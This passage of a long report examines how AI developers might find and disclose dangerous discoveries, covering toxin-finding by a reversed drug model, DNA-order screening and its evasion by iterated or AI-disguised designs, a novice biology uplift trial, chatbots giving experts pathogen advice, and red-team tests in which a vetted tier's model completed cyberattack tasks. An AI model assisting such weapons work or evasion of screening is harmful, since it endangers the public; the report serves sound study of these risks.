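6. Record consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, add the tasks to the archive, and start again.

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was used for both parts, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed when asked to make three simple changes to a sentence.

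Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated judge's scores matched human judgments fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that were reported. The judge's scores were slightly too high, and they matched human judgments less closely on very difficult tasks.

The method is attractive for finding unknown hazards because nobody tells the scientist what to look for. But about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from complete and a hazard could easily have been missing from the archive. The results also depended on which model played the scientist. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o in that role, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract and spanning several disciplines.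 Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models, and they present the method as an addition to existing safety tests. The models they used are now long out of date. Newer ones should invent harder tasks and solve more of them, but this experiment cannot show whether they would find anything dangerous.

Scoring is unreliable on very difficult tasks, which is a serious problem because a new danger would probably appear in those tasks. Some dangerous abilities are easy to score, however. If a model claims to have factored a huge number into primes, a program can multiply the factors together and check. No program can confirm as easily that a new molecule would poison people, so automated discovery is better suited to hazards in software and mathematics than to those in biology and chemistry.

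Lu and colleagues used a sealed environment with no network access to run every program the scientist wrote. The search for hazards can itself do harm. In 2026, AI agents under test reached the systems of real companies, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes one case.

### Reversing a harmless goal

Many scientific AI systems search for something good while avoiding something bad, and a tester can reverse that goal to see what the system finds. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues took a model they had trained to find non-toxic drugs and made it look for toxic compounds instead. Vox reported that it identified tens of thousands of dangerous compounds in less than six hours, including some very similar to the nerve agent VX. The team withheld some details of its method on the advice of safety experts.

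The experiment showed that a tool built for medicine could be used to find poisons with very little extra work. But the results were computer predictions, and somebody would still have had to make the compounds. The reversed model found new examples of a known kind of danger because somebody had already trained it to predict toxicity, and it could not have found a kind of harm that nobody had measured.

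Biological models have since become more capable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, that researchers have used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, which may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. They warn that others could repurpose such models to design viruses that harm people. They are less worried about general-purpose chatbots, which they say add little to what a person can find on the internet. But the studies they cite for this are from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI now puts its flagship model in its High category for biological risk.

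A developer can do much of this exercise on paper. It can list the goal of each of its scientific tools, write down the opposite, and decide which tools need protection. For example, a system that keeps a power grid stable could also be used to search for the disturbance most likely to bring the grid down. The paper exercise produces no list of weapons for anyone to steal, but it does not show how easy the reversal would be. The six-hour search did show this, which made Urbina's warning persuasive.

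### Screening what AI systems produce

The methods so far test models, but a dangerous finding can also turn up in ordinary research. Tomašev and colleagues describe how an automated laboratory might catch one when an AI research agent sends it a DNA sequence to make. Most existing screens compare the sequence with those of known pathogens, but a new design may resemble none of them. A separate AI system would therefore predict the molecule's structure and function. If the predicted danger exceeded a set limit, the order would stop and people would review it.

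They point out two weaknesses. An attacker could keep altering a dangerous design until the screening system passed it, so the laboratory would need several different systems and need to update them often. Somebody with a desktop DNA printer could also avoid the laboratory. They suggest building printers that work only with digitally signed permission from a certified source.

Mathematics and software never reach a laboratory, so somebody has to screen them when the model produces them. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human experts can keep up, because it may become impossible for any scientist to carefully review a large share of the new knowledge in their own field.

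### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts were a by-product of measuring the model's capability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that they came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The company had expanded such tests because its models were doing so well on the old ones. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

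Most hazards that nobody has named look harmless. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) describes one result that would in theory let computers multiply large grids of numbers in fewer steps, though nobody had yet found a case where it saved time. But within about a week, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that OpenAI's release had worried some of the world's leading cryptographers.

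The reported preparations for the release did not include a search for results that could help an attacker, though OpenAI may have carried one out privately. OpenAI consulted AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians that advises AI companies on presenting and releasing mathematical results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had urged companies to publish promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power they used. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI planned corrections and better citations but did not release its prompts.

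AGMAI's advice makes sense for mathematics, because publishing quickly lets others check the work and build on it. But it leaves less time to look for dangers, and publishing the prompts would help others repeat any dangerous result. Some mathematicians want to go further and stop the testing. The Indian Express's *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which says that AGMAI opened its first statement by telling AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. AGMAI feared that the companies would get ahead of everyone else in the field. If companies stopped this testing, they would lose their best chance of finding a mathematical hazard before release.

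Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), staff confirm that a software flaw matters for security, and a security engineer reviews every report of a flaw found by an automated system. The report goes privately to whoever maintains the software. The policy covers flaws in other people's software, so it would not apply to a theorem that weakens an encryption method.

Three weeks after the manuscripts, OpenAI announced more results, and its handling of them shows that a check for correctness can miss a dangerous result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October the company claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do, and the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing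 it. On the same day, OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the result that cryptographers later used to devise attacks on encryption based on structured lattices.

Nobody has shown that those attacks threaten real systems, so publishing the refutation may well have been right. But a committee that checks only whether a proof is correct will not notice what else the proof makes possible.

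### Four warning signs

A specialist who spent one day on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about three years. A quicker first pass could ask four questions about the harm a finding might do:

- Is it cheap, so that a small group with ordinary skills and equipment could cause it?
- Is it hard to defend against, because a defence would take years or may not exist?
- Is it wide in effect, because many people or systems are exposed?
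- Is it irreversible?

One simple rule would be to send a finding to a specialist if at least two answers are "yes" or "unknown". The table applies this rule to some real and some hypothetical findings.

| Finding | Cheap? | Hard to defend against? | Wide? | Irreversible? | Specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Erdős's problem about points | No known harm | No | No | No | No |
| Theoretical shortcut for multiplying grids of numbers | No known harm | No | No | No | No |
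| Unknown flaw in a popular browser | Yes | No, engineers can patch it | Yes | Partly, stolen data stays stolen | Yes |
| List of molecules that a model predicts are toxic | No, somebody must make them | Yes, for people exposed without warning | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Design for a mirror bacterium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unknown | Yes, if it leads to a practical attack | Yes, if it does | Yes, if it does | Yes |
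| Practical attack on encryption in use | Yes | Yes, replacement takes years | Yes | Yes, for messages already copied | Yes |

No single question is enough. Screening only for hazards that are easy to make would miss mirror bacteria, which would be extremely hard to make but might spread everywhere. An answer of "unknown" has to count as a warning, because when a discovery first appears, nobody can say much about how hard it would be to use.

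The first pass would take 62 hours, at ten minutes for each of the 372 groups of manuscripts. If 5% of the groups then went to a specialist for a week each, that would add about 19 weeks of work, which a small team could finish in a month. Many referrals would be false alarms, since few mathematical results can cause harm.

The table is an easy test, because people had already thought about the dangers of everything in it. An organizer could run a fairer test by giving reviewers older results without telling them what happened next. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be a good choice. OpenAI said at the time that the refutation reopened questions about how quickly computers could solve certain problems. A reviewer who knew that encryption depends on problems being slow to solve would have had a reason to refer the result.

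The rule would still miss dangers that come from combining results. Two theorems may each be harmless until somebody uses them together, so reviewers would have to recheck old findings as new ones appear. AI could help because it can compare thousands of papers quickly. But Tomašev and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. The company would also have to guard an AI reviewer's list of the most dangerous results as closely as the findings themselves.

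### Reports after release

Some hazards come to light only after release, when far more people examine a result than any company could employ. Mathematicians started finding mistakes in OpenAI's manuscripts almost at once, and thezvi reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Withdrawal works for errors, because readers stop relying on a withdrawn proof, but it does not work for dangerous results. The Free Press Journal says that OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, which is good scholarly practice but would leave a dangerous proof available to everyone.

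Incident reports can reveal accidents and clumsy attacks that nobody predicted, and they show that a hazard is real in a way that no test can. But they have a similar weakness, because somebody must first suffer the harm, or come close to it, and notice. Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford, told *The Times* that anyone who had broken widely used encryption would do best to keep quiet and use it. An absence of reports is therefore weakest as evidence about the hazards that attackers would most want to keep secret.

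Researchers could report hazards much earlier than victims if they had somewhere to take a worrying result. After the Urbina experiment, Vox argued that it was unfair to expect ordinary biologists and AI researchers to decide alone what was safe to publish, and called for security and biosecurity experts to set up a process for researchers to consult them. In October 2026, OpenAI had a panel of distinguished mathematicians to advise it on releasing proofs. A similar panel for hazards would need cryptographers, biologists and security engineers, and would have to see results before publication.

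## How to tell a real danger from a false alarm

A panel that reviewed findings before publication would spend most of its time on false alarms, even if the people referring findings to it were good at spotting danger. Very few research results could cause a catastrophe, so a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 findings, of which 10 are dangerous. A screen catches 95% of the dangerous findings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it flags 9.5 dangerous findings and 499.5 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged finding is dangerous is under 2%. Somebody who hears that the screen is "95% accurate" may wrongly assume that a flagged finding is almost certainly dangerous.

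The screen is still worth having. It cuts the number of findings specialists must read from 10,000 to 509, and only about 1 in 19,000 of the findings it clears is dangerous. But if each alarm took a specialist a week, the 509 alarms would take one person about ten years. Reviewers who reject more than fifty false alarms for each real one may also stop reading carefully.

Further checks help a great deal, provided they don't repeat the first check's mistakes. The table assumes that all the checks have the same error rates, that their errors are independent, and that a finding stays on the list only if every check flags it.

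| Number of checks | Dangerous findings still flagged | Harmless findings still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 27% |
| 3 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 87% |

Every extra check also misses some real dangers. Three checks together miss an average of 1.4 of the 10 dangerous findings, compared with 0.5 for one check. Reviewers with similar training will also make some of the same mistakes, so the later checks should use a different kind of evidence.

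False alarms are much less of a problem where real hazards are common, as in software. Early in Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source programs, the technology site Tom's Hardware objected that the company's claims of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. According to Anthropic's public record, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. A screen as accurate as the one in the example would reach that confirmation rate only if nearly half of the items it examined were real flaws.

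The 94.2% figure includes minor flaws and some that other people had already reported, so the share that are dangerous is lower. People searching for catastrophic findings should expect a far lower success rate, and a company's good record with software flaws is not a reason to believe its alarm about a pathogen.

### Six levels of evidence

The evidence for a claimed hazard can range from one researcher's word to a working demonstration. Stronger evidence usually takes more effort to gather, and at some point gathering it can create the danger.

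| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | When gathering it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder's claim | Somebody believes the hazard exists | Whether they are mistaken or exaggerating | When announcing it tells rivals where to look |
| Expert reading | Specialists see no error in the reasoning | Whether it works in practice | When each new reader could leak it |
| Independent replication | Other people get the same result | Whether it would cause harm outside the test | When the result is itself a weapon |
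| Test on a harmless substitute | The method works on something similar | Whether the real target behaves the same way | When success teaches people to do the real thing |
| Controlled trial with people | How much a tool helps the kind of people in the trial | How much it would help more skilled people | When participants gain a dangerous skill |
| Full demonstration | The hazard is real | How reliably it works elsewhere | When nobody can contain or undo the effects |

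Experts can settle a good deal in mathematics by reading the work. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that three researchers who had reviewed Anthropic's main lattice paper called the attack completely impractical. Anthropic also published its main claims in a form that a computer can check, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. People still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions fit the encryption in use.

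Not every finding has to go through all the levels. If somebody claims a practical way to break an encryption method, a full demonstration is easy and almost harmless. A reviewer creates a new pair of keys, sends the finder the public one, and waits to see whether the finder can work out the secret one. The keys protect nobody's real data, and the test reveals nothing about the method. A full demonstration is impossible for an attack that needs a large quantum computer. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits said the lattice results are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet.

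Biology is the hardest case, because replicating a result can mean making the pathogen. Researchers can often avoid this by testing one part of the claim. For example, one team used AI to disguise dangerous genetic sequences, then ran them through the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The software missed thousands of them.

A sensible rule is to stop before any step whose product could do serious harm if stolen, and to decide using the evidence already available. Reviewers should also ask whether the next test could change what they do. If they would keep a pathogen design secret whether it had a 20% or a 90% chance of working, they have no reason to build it.

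### What a tiny risk estimate is worth

When a full demonstration is too dangerous, reviewers have to rely on calculation, and the calculated risk may be extremely small. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why nobody should take such a number at face value. An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe has assumed that the argument behind the calculation is sound, and the chance that it is wrong is usually much higher than one in a billion.

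Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The full probability of catastrophe is:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader thinks it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that even if it does, the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the roughly one in a billion risk if the report is sound. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

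The chance that a paper has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds: a wrong underlying theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the arithmetic.

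The safety review of a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State contained a flawed argument. Physicists had estimated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year that the collider would produce matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument used the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument does not mean the danger is real.

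*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure indicates only that he thought the risk negligible.

The method's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that chance were one in a million in the example, instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the number is very hard to find, but their point still holds, because a report that omits it may leave out the larger part of the risk.

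Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe and no argument against it is perfect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem as *Pascal's mugging*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs every ordinary consideration. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to, and the two risks cancel out. Reviewers of AI findings could apply this by asking anyone who raises an alarm to describe how the harm could happen. But they should accept a rough description, because a new hazard may be hard to describe in detail.

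Using several independent arguments reduces the risk that a hidden flaw in one of them will lead to the wrong conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and they share no assumptions, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 1 million. The later review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments for this reason. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team make an objective assessment while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the teams take turns criticizing each other's work.

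### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the atomic bomb used calculations of this kind to rule out the possibility, feared by Edward Teller, that it might ignite the atmosphere. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) quotes Hans Bethe's account of how they did it. Teller raised the question with a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If each reaction set off more, the fire might spread around the world.

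Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave it to Emil Konopinski, whose more detailed work satisfied Bethe that ignition was impossible. By the first test, in July 1945, Bethe worried only that the bomb might fail, because he had helped design the part that started its chain reaction. The evening before, Enrico Fermi had jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, briefly thought the atmosphere was on fire when he saw how long the flash lasted.

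Bethe said catastrophe was impossible, which makes the first term of the formula zero, so all the risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument. With the illustrative numbers from Ord and colleagues, the chance of catastrophe was one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so the expected loss was about 2,300 deaths. The project's leaders might reasonably have accepted that risk during a world war, but it is much too large to ignore, and the people who bore it had no say.

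The physicists had good reasons for their confidence, since two people had examined the question, the second in detail. But both relied on the same young theory of nuclear reactions, so their arguments were only partly independent. The physicists were also unsure about other aspects of the test. Their bets on its yield ranged from nothing to 45 kilotons, and the actual yield was about 22. A calculation with a large enough safety margin can be right despite that much uncertainty, as this one was. But the yield estimate for the Castle Bravo test was wrong because it ignored a reaction in lithium.

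The successful test in 1945 does not show that the risk was zero. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 100, the physicists would still have had a 99% chance of seeing the same result.

Developers who judge an AI finding harmless may calculate that an attack would take longer than the age of the universe, but the main risk is that they have overlooked a shortcut. Having an independent team look for one would do more to reduce that risk than making the estimate more precise.

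### A trial with 153 novices

Calculation is of little use for estimating how much an AI model would help a person make a biological weapon, because that depends on how people learn and what they get wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on the question to measure *uplift*, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the means they already had.

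Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless substitute that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

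The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rate for the three core tasks that forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |

The difference on the main measure is far too small to distinguish from chance, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing people's chances of success by about three-quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely.

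The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, so the experiment cannot show that AI made no difference.

The rest of the evidence suggests a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect, and they chose this analysis after the trial. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

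The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence about anyone else. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and some of the tasks were easier than the real ones. They may also have used the AI poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

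The trial was also out of date almost at once, because four new leading models came out while it was under way, according to one of its organizers, writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are measuring the right thing. This could work for a model that a company can restrict later, but not for one whose weights are published before the trial ends, because the company can no longer restrict it.

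Quicker tests on computers have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both results could easily be right. AI may be much better at answering questions about biology than at helping a beginner keep cells alive, and making a weapon requires laboratory work too.

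Experts' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the null result and one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Even a large laboratory effect is just one part of an estimate of danger. The experts thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

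### What alarming expert tests show

In the summer of 2025, while the trial was running, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and described a plan for releasing the pathogen. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He was most disturbed that the chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. The company added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company.

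Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots, several of them from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that these conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act. Google said its biologists had found that the information in Esvelt's conversations was already public. The companies were responding to the conversations the newspaper showed them, which did not include Relman's session, so nobody has publicly answered his account.

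Relman and the developers could both be right, because their claims are about different things. As an expert, Relman is well qualified to judge whether a plan is scientifically sound. But he cannot tell from reading it whether a novice could carry it out, because he already has the knowledge a novice lacks. The Hong trial supports the developers on this point. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together.

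The trial tested novices, so it does not support the developers' case on skilled users. Jens Kuhn, who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, told the newspaper that experienced people may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Advice on planning could help them even if it never helped a beginner. Relman's experience is evidence of this, since the chatbot gave ideas to somebody who already knew the field. No trial with novices can contradict his report, though it is one person's account of one session.

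In a better test, experienced biologists would plan a comparable but harmless project, some with AI and some with only the internet, and judges would score the plans without knowing which were made with AI. The comparison would also test the developers' argument that the information is already public, because if it is public and easy to find, both groups should do about equally well. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, though he expects experts to be harder to recruit than novices, and success at new research to be harder to define.

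Until somebody runs such a trial, a developer should respond to an expert's alarm by adding temporary safeguards and investigating, since the safeguards do relatively little harm if the alarm is false. A public argument about the transcripts is unlikely to settle whether the danger is real, because the most worrying details are secret and readers have to decide which experts to believe.

### Proving a result without revealing it

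Cryptographers have partly solved the problem of proving a secret claim. The simplest tool is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a text of any length. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code or to find another text that gives the same one. It works like a sealed envelope:

1. The finder writes a full description of the finding and adds some random characters, so that nobody can identify the text by guessing.
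2. A computer calculates the hash, which the finder publishes while keeping the description secret.
3. When it is safe, the finder publishes the description and the random characters.
4. Anybody can calculate the hash again and confirm that the finder has not changed a word.

Anthropic keeps a public list of hashes, each calculated from the details of one software flaw. The list had 7,349 hashes by 2 November 2026. The company reveals the affected program when the agreed period of secrecy ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a note. Otherwise, a finder could publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than a hash's first appearance on the list.

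A hash proves that the finder had a certain text, but not that the text is true. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced secret weaknesses in encryption. Publishing a hash with the announcement would still have let outsiders check a few years later whether the companies had described the weaknesses honestly, and it would not have helped attackers.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say the attack would need about one-twentieth as many *qubits*, the basic units of a quantum computer, as earlier estimates. They did not want to publish instructions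 for the attack, but they thought an unsupported claim could also do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence.

Google's secret was a *circuit*, the list of operations that the quantum computer would perform. The company wrote a program that ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the operations and qubits. Other software then produced a short proof that the program had run correctly on some circuit and reported those counts. Anybody can check the proof without seeing the circuit. A circuit that gave wrong answers 1% of the time would have almost no chance of passing all 9,024 tests, and one that was wrong 0.1% of the time would pass about once in 8,000 attempts.

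The proof covers less than the headline claim. According to Google's white paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the proof shows that the company has a circuit of a stated size that performs one important step of the attack correctly on most inputs. The estimate of how long a real machine would take also depends on hardware assumptions, which the proof does not test. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called the proof a reasonable use of the technique, in principle, for a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

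Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a false alarm that passed Google's check. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of a circuit that seemed to need fewer than half as many operations as Google's and none of the most demanding kind. The circuit actually used almost 6 million of the most demanding operations and broke the rules of quantum computing. The firm had found mistakes in Google's checking program that let operations go uncounted. Google corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect its own scientific claims.

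As Trail of Bits says, a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust. Readers no longer have to trust the scientists' judgment, but they have to trust the software that produces and checks the proof. The firm could find the mistakes only because Google had published its checking program, so a finder who uses this method should publish everything except the finding itself.

Even a perfect proof reveals some information. Every reader of Google's proof learned that a more efficient attack exists and roughly how large it is, which could encourage a rival to look for it. A proof of the secret weaknesses of December 2026 would probably also have had to name the encryption method, which the companies were trying to hide.

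The technique works only for claims that a computer program can check. A program can test whether a circuit gives the right answers, but not whether a new virus would spread between people. So a biologist with an alarming result still has to show it to reviewers, and the public has to trust them.

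## Who gains from disclosure and how long secrets last

After reviewers confirm that a finding is dangerous, somebody has to decide whom to tell and when. Much of that decision depends on how long defenders need to fix the problem and whether they can finish before attackers rediscover the finding or get it from a leak.

### Comparing two times

Suppose attackers will rediscover a finding four months after somebody first discovers it.

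| | Flaw in a program | Weakness in an encryption method |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | 3 months | 4 years |
| Time until attackers have it | 4 months | 4 months |
| Head start | 1 month | None |
| Time attackers can use it | None | 44 months |

Keeping the software flaw secret protects everyone, provided the three months include the time users take to install the patch. Keeping the encryption weakness secret only shortens the danger from 48 months to 44.

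In practice, nobody knows when rediscovery will happen. If it is equally likely in every month and takes four months on average, the chance that a secret lasts *t* months is e^(−t/4). The three-month patch then has a 47% chance of being ready before rediscovery, and the four-year replacement has about 1 chance in 163,000. More searchers shorten the average time to rediscovery. If three laboratories would each need a year on average to make the same discovery, the first will make it after four months on average.

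A public warning that leaves out the details can change both how long a fix takes and how soon attackers find the weakness. Suppose a warning about the encryption persuades organizations to replace it in two years instead of four, but also sends attackers looking, so that they succeed after three months. They can then use the weakness for 21 months instead of 44, so the warning is worth giving. The same warning about the software flaw would do only harm, because users would have no patch to install yet, and rediscovery after two months would eliminate the head start. This supports OpenAI and Anthropic's decision in December 2026 to tell everyone to upgrade their encryption but keep the methods for exploiting its weaknesses secret.

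### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, applied the same reasoning to a whole model, Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

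Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and it had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from using its own for attacks. It therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to organizations that maintain important software, to let them fix the worst flaws before attackers could find them as easily.

The first recipients were eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the project on 2 June to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these new organizations could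 affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish the new list, but SecurityWeek cites a *Financial Times* report that the list included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

This choice of recipients makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few copies of a dangerous tool. It also gives a private company a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete on talent and data, now also compete on access to models that two AI companies control.

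Anthropic widened access again on 6 October by merging Glasswing with a second programme and dividing applicants into three tiers. Regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers with a good record can apply for the lowest tier, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The middle tier lets organizations carry out authorized test attacks. The highest tier is for those who test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the US government helps vet each member.

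To test whether the tiers differ in practice, Anthropic gave the model tasks from multi-stage cyberattacks. The public version refused every time. The lowest tier's version blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while the middle tier's version blocked none and completed 34. The middle tier therefore has no technical barrier to this kind of attack, and Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring that tier's members.

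### Many flaws found, few fixed

The best public record of what happened to the flaws covers those in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the counts for May, and Anthropic publishes the latest counts.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
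| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

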